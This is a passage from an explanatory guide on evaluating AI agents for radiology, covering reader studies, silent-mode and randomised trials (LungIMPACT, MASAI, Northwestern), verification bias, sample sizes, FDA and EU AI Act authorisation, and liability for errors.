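A hospital can keep the two opinions independent by running the agent without the doctor's answer and withholding its result until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. The agent can then act as a critic that interrupts only when the two disagree. In the worked example, if every case is a yes-or-no question, they disagree in 34 cases. The agent is right in 22 of these, so the doctor can correct an error, and wrong in the other 12, where the doctor has to reject its advice. The agent doesn't interrupt in the 8 cases where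 both are wrong, because they give the same answer.

A critic can give reasons as well as a different answer. Everett's system produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments for and against each diagnosis, although it omitted the table in 10% of cases where the doctor had answered first. For imaging, such comments would be most useful if they referred to a specific place on the scan. This workflow saves no reading time, so its value depends entirely on the errors it prevents.

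### Loss of skill

A reader study lasts days or weeks, which is too short to show how doctors may change over months of working with an agent. Everett and colleagues list the loss of clinical skill among the risks of relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight suspicious growths on the live video.

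The comparison includes only examinations performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Loss of skill is a plausible cause, but the study was observational and cannot establish it. The patients examined later may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of centres that never adopted the software would have helped to rule out such changes. Searching a moving video for growths also differs from reading a stored scan, which a radiologist can re-examine, so the 6-point drop cannot be used to estimate the effect in radiology.

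The possibility that doctors lose skill still affects how a hospital should test an agent. Suppose the doctor in the worked example drops from 70 right answers to 64 after a year of using the agent, while the pair still scores 80. A new reader study would show a gain of 16 points instead of 10, and the agent would look more useful because the doctor had become worse. To detect this, the hospital needs to measure its doctors' unaided accuracy before it introduces the agent, then test them again later with new cases of similar difficulty. Regular reading without the agent would supply the later measurements and give doctors practice for days when the agent is unavailable.

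## Running a prospective clinical evaluation

A reader study uses stored scans, so a wrong answer harms nobody. In a prospective evaluation, a hospital writes a plan and then runs the system on patients as they arrive. The system has to work despite failed uploads, late records and radiologists with full reading lists, and the hospital can follow what happens to each patient afterwards.

Most published results of this kind come from software simpler than an imaging agent. Janus-Pro-CXR, Aidoc's First Read and Northwestern Medicine's report writer each draft a report from images. The LungIMPACT and MASAI trials tested detectors that label X-rays or score mammograms. Parkland Health in Dallas has tested what it calls an agent, but the system reads radiologists' reports rather than images.

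None of the six studies tested a tool-calling imaging agent. Somebody may have run a prospective trial of one by December 2026, but the evidence Fan and colleagues mapped comes mostly from benchmarks, which suggests such trials are rare at best. A hospital considering an agent can learn from the six studies how to run an evaluation and how one can mislead, but not how well its agent will perform.

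### From silent mode to a trial

A cautious hospital exposes patients to the system gradually.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What it can show | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Only the evaluation team | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients, speed, how often the software fails | Missing outputs or missed findings exceed a limit fixed in advance |
| Supervised pilot | A few trained radiologists, who check every answer | How doctors use the output, reading time, faults that nobody foresaw | A serious error by the system gets into a signed report |
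| Randomised trial | Doctors treating or reporting on one group of patients | Whether the system changes diagnosis, treatment or health | An independent committee finds clear harm at a planned check |

The hospital should write down the limits before it starts, because a team that has spent a year on a project is likely to excuse a bad month. It also needs to restrict how often it checks a trial's results. If it tests for a difference five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk of stopping for a difference that does not exist is about 14%. Committees therefore usually require much stronger evidence at early checks than at the end.

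### What silent mode can catch

Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes Parkland's system for searching radiology reports for recommendations that the patient have another scan. Hospitals often fail to act on these recommendations. The team built the system by prompting Llama-3 70B, a language model from Meta. In a sample of 10,000 reports, it correctly flagged 513, while the existing method, which relies on radiologists inserting a standard phrase, caught 83.

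Parkland then ran the system silently for three months on more than 120,000 studies, and it flagged 9,600 of them, or about 8%. That is more than the test sample would predict. The system was 98.7% accurate on that sample, so at most 130 of its 10,000 answers were wrong, and it cannot have flagged more than about 640 reports, or 6.4%. Either the live reports contained more recommendations or the system raised more false alarms on them. A silent run reveals such a difference before anyone phones a patient, and checking a few hundred flags would show which explanation is right. The run could not show whether the flags would have led to completed scans or better diagnoses, which the researchers leave to further work.

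The Northwestern study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), included a silent test on images. Its model drafts a report on any plain X-ray within seconds. A second program searched the drafts for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill. The program was meant to raise an alert only for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed action, and not, for example, for a small one after chest surgery. For 80 days it screened every X-ray with a drafted report, and no clinician saw the alerts.

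| | Target pneumothorax | No target pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 54 | 78 |
| No alert | 9 | 97,564 | 97,573 |
| Total | 33 | 97,618 | 97,651 |

The sensitivity is 24 of 33, or 72.7%, and the specificity is 99.9%. The specificity is of little use here because only about one X-ray in 3,000 showed the target condition. The counts are more useful, since they show that the system missed nine patients with the condition and raised 54 alerts on X-rays without it, about two for every correct alert.

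In 32 of those 54 alerts, the patient did have a pneumothorax, and six of these cases had led the radiologist to call the clinical team. The other 22 patients had none, according to the radiologist's report. The share of all alerts that were correct is therefore 31% for the exact target, 38% for any case that led to a call and 72% for any pneumothorax. A hospital should choose one of these definitions of a correct alert before it sees the results.

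With about one alert a day across 12 hospitals, false alarms would take up little time. Missed cases are the greater worry. With only 33 target cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, so the system did better on obvious ones. Doctors could not treat the absence of an alert as reassurance that a patient had no pneumothorax.

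The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, and radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Nobody received the alerts, so the difference is only the time they might save. One patient went home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax that the preliminary reading had missed, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

Cases like that create an ethical problem for any silent evaluation, because the hospital's computer may hold a warning that nobody reads. A reasonable compromise is to have someone outside the treating team check urgent alerts as soon as the radiologist has signed the report. By then the radiologist's independent answer is on record, so the check can protect the patient without spoiling the comparison.

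### The bias from checking only some patients

To calculate sensitivity, a hospital has to know which patients the system missed. Following up every patient is expensive, but checking only the flagged cases, or only those where the system and the radiologist disagree, makes the system look better than it is.

In LungIMPACT, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that English family doctors had requested (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). A commercial detector, qXR, read each X-ray, as did a radiologist or a radiographer trained to report. The researchers then used hospital records to identify the 558 patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

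| Patients with lung cancer | Human report abnormal | Human report normal |
|---|---|---|
| qXR abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| qXR normal | 22 | 33 |

qXR gave an abnormal result for 503 of the 558. What a hospital would have concluded depends on whom it followed up:

| Patients followed up | Cancers found | Cancers with abnormal qXR result | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with an abnormal qXR result | 503 | 503 | 100% |
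| Those with an abnormal result from qXR or the human | 525 | 503 | 96% |
| Everyone | 558 | 503 | 90% |

The 33 patients whom both called normal appear only in the last row. They waited longest for a diagnosis, a median of 177 days after the X-ray, compared with 38 days for those whom both called abnormal. Some of their tumours may not have been visible on the X-ray, but a review of only the disagreements would have left these patients out, so nobody would have checked.

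Even the 90% figure overstates how well qXR detects tumours, because any abnormal finding counted as a success, including an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumour the software missed.

Other large evaluations have relied on partial checking. Respiratory Therapy describes one at Northwell Health, covering 32,501 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Expert radiologists decided the cases where Aidoc's detector and the radiologist disagreed, but if both missed a clot, the scan counted as an agreement. The Northwestern pneumothorax test has a related weakness, because its reference standard was the radiologist's own report. Some radiologists in the health system could also open the model's draft before writing that report, and a draft that mentioned no pneumothorax may have made a few of them less likely to look for one.

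A hospital can correct most of the bias by checking a random sample of the patients whom nobody flagged. Suppose an agent flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 500 of these have the disease. The hospital checks 900 of the other 9,000 at random and finds five more cases. Each patient in the sample stands for ten, so the agent missed about 50, and its sensitivity is

$$\frac{500}{500 + 50} = 91\%.$$

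Five cases are few, and the plausible range runs from about 81% to 97%. But without the sample, the hospital would have reported 100%.

Checking disagreements is still worthwhile for the patients concerned, though it takes a lot of work. In LungIMPACT, qXR and the human report differed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action for 4,994, or 19% of those reviewed. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which equals 4,994 plus the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

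### The supervised pilot

Once the silent results are acceptable, a few radiologists can begin to use the output while they remain responsible for every report. The Northwestern drafts reached this stage, and radiologists could open a draft as a template, edit it and sign. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays reported this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they used the model.

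Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29 seconds (15.5%), with a 95% margin of error of about 21 seconds either way. Huang and colleagues put the total saving at just over 63 hours, or only 19 seconds per X-ray. The 29-second figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between radiologists, so a hospital planning its staffing should probably use 19 seconds.

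Radiologists in the same sections who did not use the model got no faster over the same period, which makes a general speed-up a less likely explanation for the result. But the study did not randomise the X-rays. Radiologists chose when to open a draft, and they may have done so more often for simple cases.

The report writer did not obviously harm quality. Blinded reviewers rated 400 reports that had started as its drafts and 400 that had not, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. However, the review could easily fail to detect a rise from 4% to 6% in reports that missed something important. With 400 reports in each group and a 4% miss rate in both, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.7 percentage points.

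Huang and colleagues also recorded how much the radiologists edited. Their changes came to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other body parts. Teams running pilots should track this figure over time and regularly check signed reports. Fewer edits may mean that the drafts have improved, or that the radiologists have stopped reading them carefully.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added randomisation to a closely supervised design in *From Bench to Bedside*. They randomly assigned six junior radiologists to work with or without chest X-ray reports drafted by their model, Janus-Pro-CXR. The study included 297 patients from three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and senior radiologists reviewed and revised both before the patient received the result.

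| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality, out of 5 | 4.11 | 4.37 |
| Agreement score, out of 5 | 4.09 | 4.27 |
| Time per report | 146.6 seconds | 119.4 seconds |
| Pneumonia diagnosed | 36.4% | 55.2% |

The 18.5% time saving is close to Northwestern's. But with only three radiologists in each group, one unusually quick or careful person could account for much of any difference. Analysing 297 patients does not remove this problem, because the same six people wrote all the reports.

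The change in pneumonia diagnoses is the most important result for safety and the hardest to interpret. If the percentages cover all 297 patients, radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 56 more of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior doctors the confidence to call a "possible" finding definite. The trial did not use CT or follow-up to establish whether these patients had pneumonia, so the drafts may have made diagnosis better or worse. Its main measure of quality was the opinion of expert radiologists.

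The double reading protected patients, but it also ruled out comparing their health with and without the model, because each patient received one final report that drew on both versions.

A pilot is also too small to prove that serious errors are rare. If a hospital observes no serious errors in $n$ patients, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 patients.

### Who gets the system, and who decides

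Hospitals usually make other changes when they introduce software. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after a hospital adopted a chest X-ray detector. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process. Any of these could explain the seven-day reduction. Randomisation addresses this problem by making the two groups alike in everything except whether the system is used.

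A trial can randomise patients, doctors or days. Randomising patients works well when the agent's output for one patient affects only that patient's report. It works badly for software that reorders the radiologists' worklist, because moving one patient up moves others down, including those in the comparison group. LungIMPACT therefore randomised days at each hospital. On some days, abnormal results from qXR triggered an alert in the worklist so that staff could report those X-rays first, and on other days they did not.

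A large number of cases cannot replace random allocation. Aidoc (2026) announced in June 2026 that First Read had a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA, and the company released results for it in November. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports for disagreements likely to matter clinically, without knowing which reports colleagues had written with First Read's help.

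| | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

There were 20 fewer such disagreements per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. That would be a large benefit if First Read caused it, and hiding the source of each report from the reviewers was good design. With so many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation, but selection is a more serious one. If better radiologists chose to use First Read, or if it handled more of the straightforward scans, the assisted reports would contain fewer errors even if the software did nothing. The study also relied on reviewers' opinions rather than biopsies or follow-up. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the company that released the figures sells the product, so a hospital should ask how cases were allocated before relying on the figures.

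### What to measure

Missed findings are the endpoint most directly related to an imaging agent's task. To measure them, evaluators need a sound reference standard for every patient, or at least for a random sample, and must decide which misses to count.

Reading time is much easier to collect, since reporting software logs it automatically, and a modest study can detect a change. But reading time also falls when radiologists copy a draft without checking it. A trial designed to show time savings should therefore also test whether missed findings stay below an agreed limit.

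Time to diagnosis depends on the whole hospital, so it is a fair test of whether the system helps but not of how accurately it reads scans. Patient outcomes, such as survival or cancer stage at diagnosis, matter most, but they are slow to appear, and so many other things affect them that a trial needs a very large number of patients.

The MASAI trial in Sweden is an example of choosing an endpoint close to what matters to patients. It randomised more than 105,000 women who attended breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other, software scored the mammograms and sent most to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. The main endpoint was interval cancers, which are found between one screening visit and the next and include many that an earlier reading missed. Counting cancers found at screening could have been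 misleading, because extra detections may include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers were no more common in the software group, although radiologists did far fewer readings.

### Why an accurate detector can change nothing

The rationale for LungIMPACT was that if software picks out the suspicious X-rays, staff can report them first, and patients with cancer should get a CT and a diagnosis sooner. The trial ran at five hospital groups from July 2023 to December 2024.

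| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. The stage at which doctors found the cancers was also similar in the two groups.

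The arithmetic explains much of this. Prioritisation saved 12.9 hours, while the typical patient with cancer waited 46 days, or 1,104 hours, for a diagnosis. Even if every hour saved had carried through to the end, the wait would have fallen by

$$\frac{12.9}{1{,}104} = 1.2\%.$$

Most of the delay came after the X-ray report. In April 2025, the median wait in England was two days for the report on an X-ray requested by a family doctor and 15 days for a chest CT. A patient whose report arrives half a day earlier still joins the same queue for the scanner. In the trial, only 172 CTs were done on the same day as the X-ray, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without.

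An earlier trial changed patients' follow-up as well as the speed of reporting. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) had radiographers report X-rays immediately and send patients with suspicious ones for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, though the trial included only 49 cancers. This improvement required staff to read X-rays immediately and available CT slots, but no software.

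The LungIMPACT researchers consider their result conclusive and advise English hospitals not to install worklist prioritisation for these patients. The evidence is strong for time to CT. For time to diagnosis, the 95% interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the data alone do not rule out a saving of about eight days. A saving that large is hard to believe, though, because prioritisation saved little time at the reporting stage.

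The trial tested the effect of reordering the worklist, since reporters could see qXR's findings on both kinds of day. It did not test whether the software helps them read X-rays, so it does not show that qXR is useless. Prioritisation may also work better where X-rays wait weeks for a report, or for conditions such as pneumothorax, where half an hour can matter and treatment does not depend on a place in a queue.

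Before a trial, a hospital can trace each step from the agent's output to the patient's treatment and measure how long patients wait at each one. If the agent speeds up a two-day step in a 46-day process, the hospital might do better to spend the money on shortening the longer waits.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose radiologists miss an important finding in 4% of patients, and a hospital wants to show that an agent lowers this to 3%. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates, the number of patients in each arm is

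$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0384 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}300.$$

The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 7,100 patients per arm.

With 5,300 patients in each arm, the hospital would expect about 212 missed findings without the agent and 159 with it. The conclusion depends on that difference of 53, so the reference standard has to catch findings that the radiologists missed. If reviewers overlook the same ones, much of the difference disappears.

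Several things can push the number higher. The 4% in this example is a share of all patients. If it were a share of those who have the disease, and only one patient in ten did, the trial would need 53,000 patients per arm. Randomising by day also adds patients, because people scanned on the same day share the same staff and so tend to have similar results. With $m$ patients a day and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number grows by a factor of

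$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For 50 patients a day and a correlation of just 0.01, this is 1.49, which raises 5,300 to about 7,900.

Showing that an agent does no harm also takes a large trial. If a hospital expects the miss rate to stay at 4% and wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point, it needs about 6,000 patients per arm. Most studies of time savings are much smaller.

The LungIMPACT researchers calculated that 265 patients with cancer in each group would be enough to detect a ten-day reduction from 63 days. Since about 0.6% of such X-rays lead to a diagnosis of lung cancer, they planned for 100,000 X-rays. The trial ended with 269 cancers in one group and 289 in the other.

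A single hospital may never enroll enough patients. It can run the trial with other hospitals or choose an endpoint that needs fewer patients. Enrolling only high-risk patients also reduces the number needed, though the result then applies only to them.

### Keeping the software the same

If the system changes halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two versions, one of which hospitals can no longer buy. LungIMPACT avoided this by using version 4.0 of qXR for all 17 months of the trial.

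An agent has more parts to keep unchanged during the trial: the language model, its instructions, every tool and its threshold, the guideline database and the harness that runs the calls. The hospital should record the version of each and save it with every trace. If a commercial language model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may update or withdraw it, so the hospital can ask for a dated version and a written promise to keep it available until the trial ends.

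The team can check whether the agent changes during the trial. Before the trial starts, they run the agent several times on 100 stored cases to learn how much its answers vary by chance. They then repeat the run every week. A shift larger than that chance variation means that something has changed, even if every version number is the same.

If a dangerous fault requires a software change, the hospital should pause the trial, put the corrected agent through silent mode again, and analyse the patients from before and after the change separately. Minor improvements can wait until the trial is over.

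Unchanged software can still give different answers depending on when data reach it. This caused the six Northwestern alerts that led to calls but fell outside the target. The patient's location and the readings of earlier scans had not yet reached the electronic record when the program ran, so it could not exclude the case. An agent that searches the record can have the same problem at every search, so its trace should include what each search returned and when.

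## Deciding whether an agent may be used: authorisation, responsibility and the safety argument

A hospital with good trial results for an agent still has to establish whether the law allows it to use the agent outside a study, and whether its evidence covers the intended use. It needs a precise description of that use to answer either question.

### Intended use

Regulators authorise medical software only for its intended use. *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, lists what a maker has to state: what the device does, who will use it, and how, when, where and under what conditions they will use it. The maker's evidence has to fit that statement, so results from testing a nodule detector on adults cannot support a claim about children.

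Most radiology AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. A small change in intended use can require different evidence. The FDA distinguishes software that marks suspicious spots from software that scores a spot the radiologist has already found, because a program may be good at finding lumps but bad at telling cancers from cysts.

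An agent that writes free text fits this system badly because nobody can list all its possible answers in advance. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that a drafting system might identify thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last scan. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one "would be infeasible".

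False findings also add up. Suppose a system checks each X-ray for 100 abnormalities, with a specificity of 99% for each and independent errors. The chance that a healthy patient's draft contains at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

To limit false findings to 5% of healthy patients, the system would need a specificity of about 99.95% for each of the 100 abnormalities. A maker could therefore pass a separate test for each abnormality with a system that produces a false finding for most healthy patients.

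An agent's freedom to choose its steps also makes its reliability harder to prove. In *RCR*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on a Royal College of Radiologists conference, Panagiotis Kouvaros of Safe Intelligence describes how engineers can prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same across a defined range of brightness or noise. The proof requires mathematical limits on the input, and an agent that fetches outside data and behaves differently from run to run has no such limits. Kouvaros's laboratory instead uses clinical protocols and decision rules to build test cases for the situations where an agent is most likely to fail, which can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain.

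A manufacturer can make authorisation easier by restricting the agent to a fixed list of findings, set of tools and order of steps. This removes some of the flexibility that distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program, but the loss may matter little for many hospital tasks.

### Joining cleared tools with a language model

Suppose a hospital owns a nodule detector, a heart-measuring program and a pneumothorax detector, all cleared by the FDA. The hospital connects them to a general-purpose language model that the FDA has never reviewed, and the model writes a report from their outputs.

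US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or similar signal.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
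4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

The hospital's language model arguably meets them. Under the guidance, a summary of legally marketed detection software's output counts as medical information, and the model receives only such text. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided a professional revises and finalises it. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the FDA would have regulated this use under its earlier guidance, and that the change makes room for many uses of language models.

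The argument that such an agent is a device is stronger. The FDA adds that the same summarising software remains a device if it also analyses the image to generate the findings or make measurements. An agent that takes in a scan and returns a diagnosis analyses the image, even if its language model leaves that step to other programs. Software that uses only a radiologist's written findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient is also a device, partly because the decision is too urgent for a doctor to check its basis. The guidance does not discuss language models that call image-reading tools, so a hospital should ask the FDA before relying on its own interpretation.

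The agent may also use a tool in a way the tool's clearance does not cover. A device's output generally counts as medical information only when the use follows the device's labelling. If the FDA cleared a detector to mark possible nodules and the agent describes a marked nodule as "probable cancer", the agent has turned a detection into a diagnosis, which needs different evidence.

Even if every tool is used within its label, its clearance does not cover what the language model does with the output. In the ABRA tests, one model often changed the location of a correct breast finding. A cleared detector would not have prevented that error. The separate clearances are useful evidence about each tool, but somebody still has to test the tools and the language model together.

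### What the FDA has and has not authorised

The FDA has cleared at least one product built on a foundation model, a large model trained broadly enough to serve as the basis for many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the September clearance. Although the model was trained broadly, the product is cleared only to detect and locate four categories of finding on chest X-rays: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the middle of the chest, and abnormalities around the lungs such as pneumothorax.

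Systems that draft reports are at an earlier stage. Three companies announced in 2026 that the FDA had given their products a breakthrough designation.

| Company | Announced | Product | Early results from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognita | March | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Interpretation 18% more efficient; detection of various findings improved by 16% to 65% |
| Aidoc | June | First Read, for four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays | Fewer important disagreements in assisted reports |
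| Harrison.ai | November | Drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and the patient's history | Reporting time down 49%; drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed |

*Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) gives Cognita's preliminary internal figures. Harrison.ai's figures come from its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The 63% suggests that the drafts could catch many missed findings, but a buyer would also need to know how many false findings they contained and how often they led a radiologist to miss something.

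A designation does not allow a company to sell its device, which must still meet the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness. The FDA grants a designation if it has a "reasonable expectation" that the device will provide more effective diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and will meet one of several further criteria, such as having no authorised alternative. According to NIH, a company can support its request with preliminary studies or design documents. The designation gives the company more contact with FDA staff and priority review.

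The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* lists 1,246 designations and 185 marketing authorisations by the end of 2025, or about 15%. Many of the other devices are still in development, so this is not a success rate, but it does show that a hospital should not assume a designated device will soon be authorised.

Palmer reported in June that the FDA had authorised neither Cognita's product nor Aidoc's, though radiology practices were already using both in research studies approved by ethics boards. In November, Harrison.ai described its software as investigational and not cleared. The announcements describe systems that draft reports, not agents that choose their own tools, so they give little indication of how the FDA would assess such agents.

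The FDA has not settled its approach. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the discussion paper received hundreds of comments.

### Changing the software after clearance

An authorisation applies to the software that the regulator reviewed, but a maker may want to retrain a detector when hospitals buy new scanners. The maker can state in a predetermined change control plan which changes it will make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application.

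For an agent, a plan could reasonably allow the maker to retrain the pneumothorax detector if its sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of cases stay above agreed limits. It could not reasonably allow the maker to add a tool for rib fractures, because that would change the agent's intended use. Replacing the language model is harder to classify. The intended use stays the same, but every tool call and every sentence of the report may change, so the maker should test the whole agent again. Tools are easy to add to an agent like EviAgent, which is a risk in a hospital because one new tool can produce a system that no regulator has reviewed.

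These plans are voluntary. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) wants the FDA to make them compulsory and to require a history of every version. It also wants hospitals to have long-term access to old versions, so that they can investigate when results change after an update. Finally, it wants makers and users to be able to report performance problems directly to the FDA.

### The petition to skip premarket review

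In October 2025 a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. Under the proposal, which Carey describes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could launch more products of those types without a new application. A clearance for triage software, which flags urgent cases, would allow it to launch only more triage software this way. The company would have to monitor its products after launch, train users and disclose more about how the products work, and existing quality rules would still apply.

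The petition's main argument was that US patients benefit less from the same technology. Makers often seek US clearance for only a few of the findings that their products can detect in Europe, because each application takes time and money. The delay harms a patient if a withheld feature would have detected their cancer. The argument is serious, though Harrison.ai also had a commercial interest in a faster route to clearance.

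RSNA replied that radiology AI may fail silently. Unlike a broken scanner, which stops, a detector that misses tumours keeps returning normal results. Success with one product is also weak evidence for another, since mammograms and brain scans differ in their physics, patients and typical faults. RSNA argued that the exemption would move risk from developers to patients and clinicians while systems for monitoring AI after launch remain underdeveloped. The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* lists what the college wanted if the FDA went ahead with the exemption, including narrower eligibility and compulsory participation in independent registries that track performance.

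The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports the agency's most persuasive evidence, which concerns applications for one type of detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared, in each case partly because the performance tests or their results were deficient. Many of the companies already had a clearance. This is direct evidence against the petition's central assumption, that a company which has passed once can be trusted to test its next product properly. However, a hold does not prove that the product would have harmed anyone, and one type of software may not represent the rest.

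The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software makes a mistake. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The same difficulty applies to any agent whose maker relies on the radiologist to catch its mistakes. The FDA instead pointed companies towards change control plans, which can speed up updates without removing the initial review.

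### European dates and duties

In the European Union, makers of medical AI must already satisfy the medical device rules and will also have to satisfy the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a product that uses AI is high-risk under the AI Act if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The vast majority of AI medical devices meet this condition, and an imaging agent for diagnosis almost certainly would too.

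The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments setting this date were in force by late July 2026. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to what the law calls stand-alone systems, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains are AI systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. A software buyer could wrongly take the term to include medical software sold without a machine.

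Makers will have to manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also monitor products after sale. An agent's trace, saved with the software versions, could provide much of the required log data.

Industry groups wanted the device rules alone to cover these duties, but the EU's lawmakers kept both sets of rules. According to Taylor Wessing, the May agreement on the amendments lets the European Commission limit requirements that duplicate the device rules. A separate Commission proposal would make the device rules the main framework, so the details may change again before 2028.

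### Who answers for an error

Suppose an agent's draft report omits a pneumothorax, the radiologist signs it, and the patient goes home and collapses. Legal liability depends on the country and the facts, and authorising the agent does not settle it. We can still ask who could have prevented the error.

If an agent misses a pneumothorax, more than one party may be at fault. The maker could be at fault if the pneumothorax was clear and within the agent's stated use, or if an unannounced update had made the agent worse. The hospital could be at fault if it ran the agent on portable films, which the label excludes, or ignored poor results in its own tests. The radiologist could be at fault if the pneumothorax was plain on the X-ray and they signed the report without looking at the image.

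It is reasonable to hold the radiologist responsible because they have the image, the training and the authority to change the report. But their signature protects patients only if they have time to check the draft. The FDA warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because people have too little time to consider other information. If a hospital introduces drafts to raise the number of reports per shift, it should not then attribute every error to the radiologist's hurried signature.

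An agent assembled from several companies' products leaves a gap in responsibility, because each company may truthfully say that its tool worked as labelled when the error arose from how the language model combined the results. RSNA points out that individual vendors may be unable to observe such interactions. A hospital that assembles the agent itself takes on the testing that a maker would normally do, and it should have the staff and insurance for that before it starts.

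Hatim Abdulhussein, who heads an innovation body in England's health service, told the conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope that "every agent should be paired with a human". His team rates each agent's reach, running time and data access, partly to work out who is responsible when no person has checked each step. A hospital can settle much of this in its contracts, which should state who reports faults, who approves changes and who can switch the agent off. For each case, the hospital should also keep the original draft, the radiologist's edits and the trace, because without them nobody can establish where an error began.

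### A safety argument for drafting chest X-ray reports

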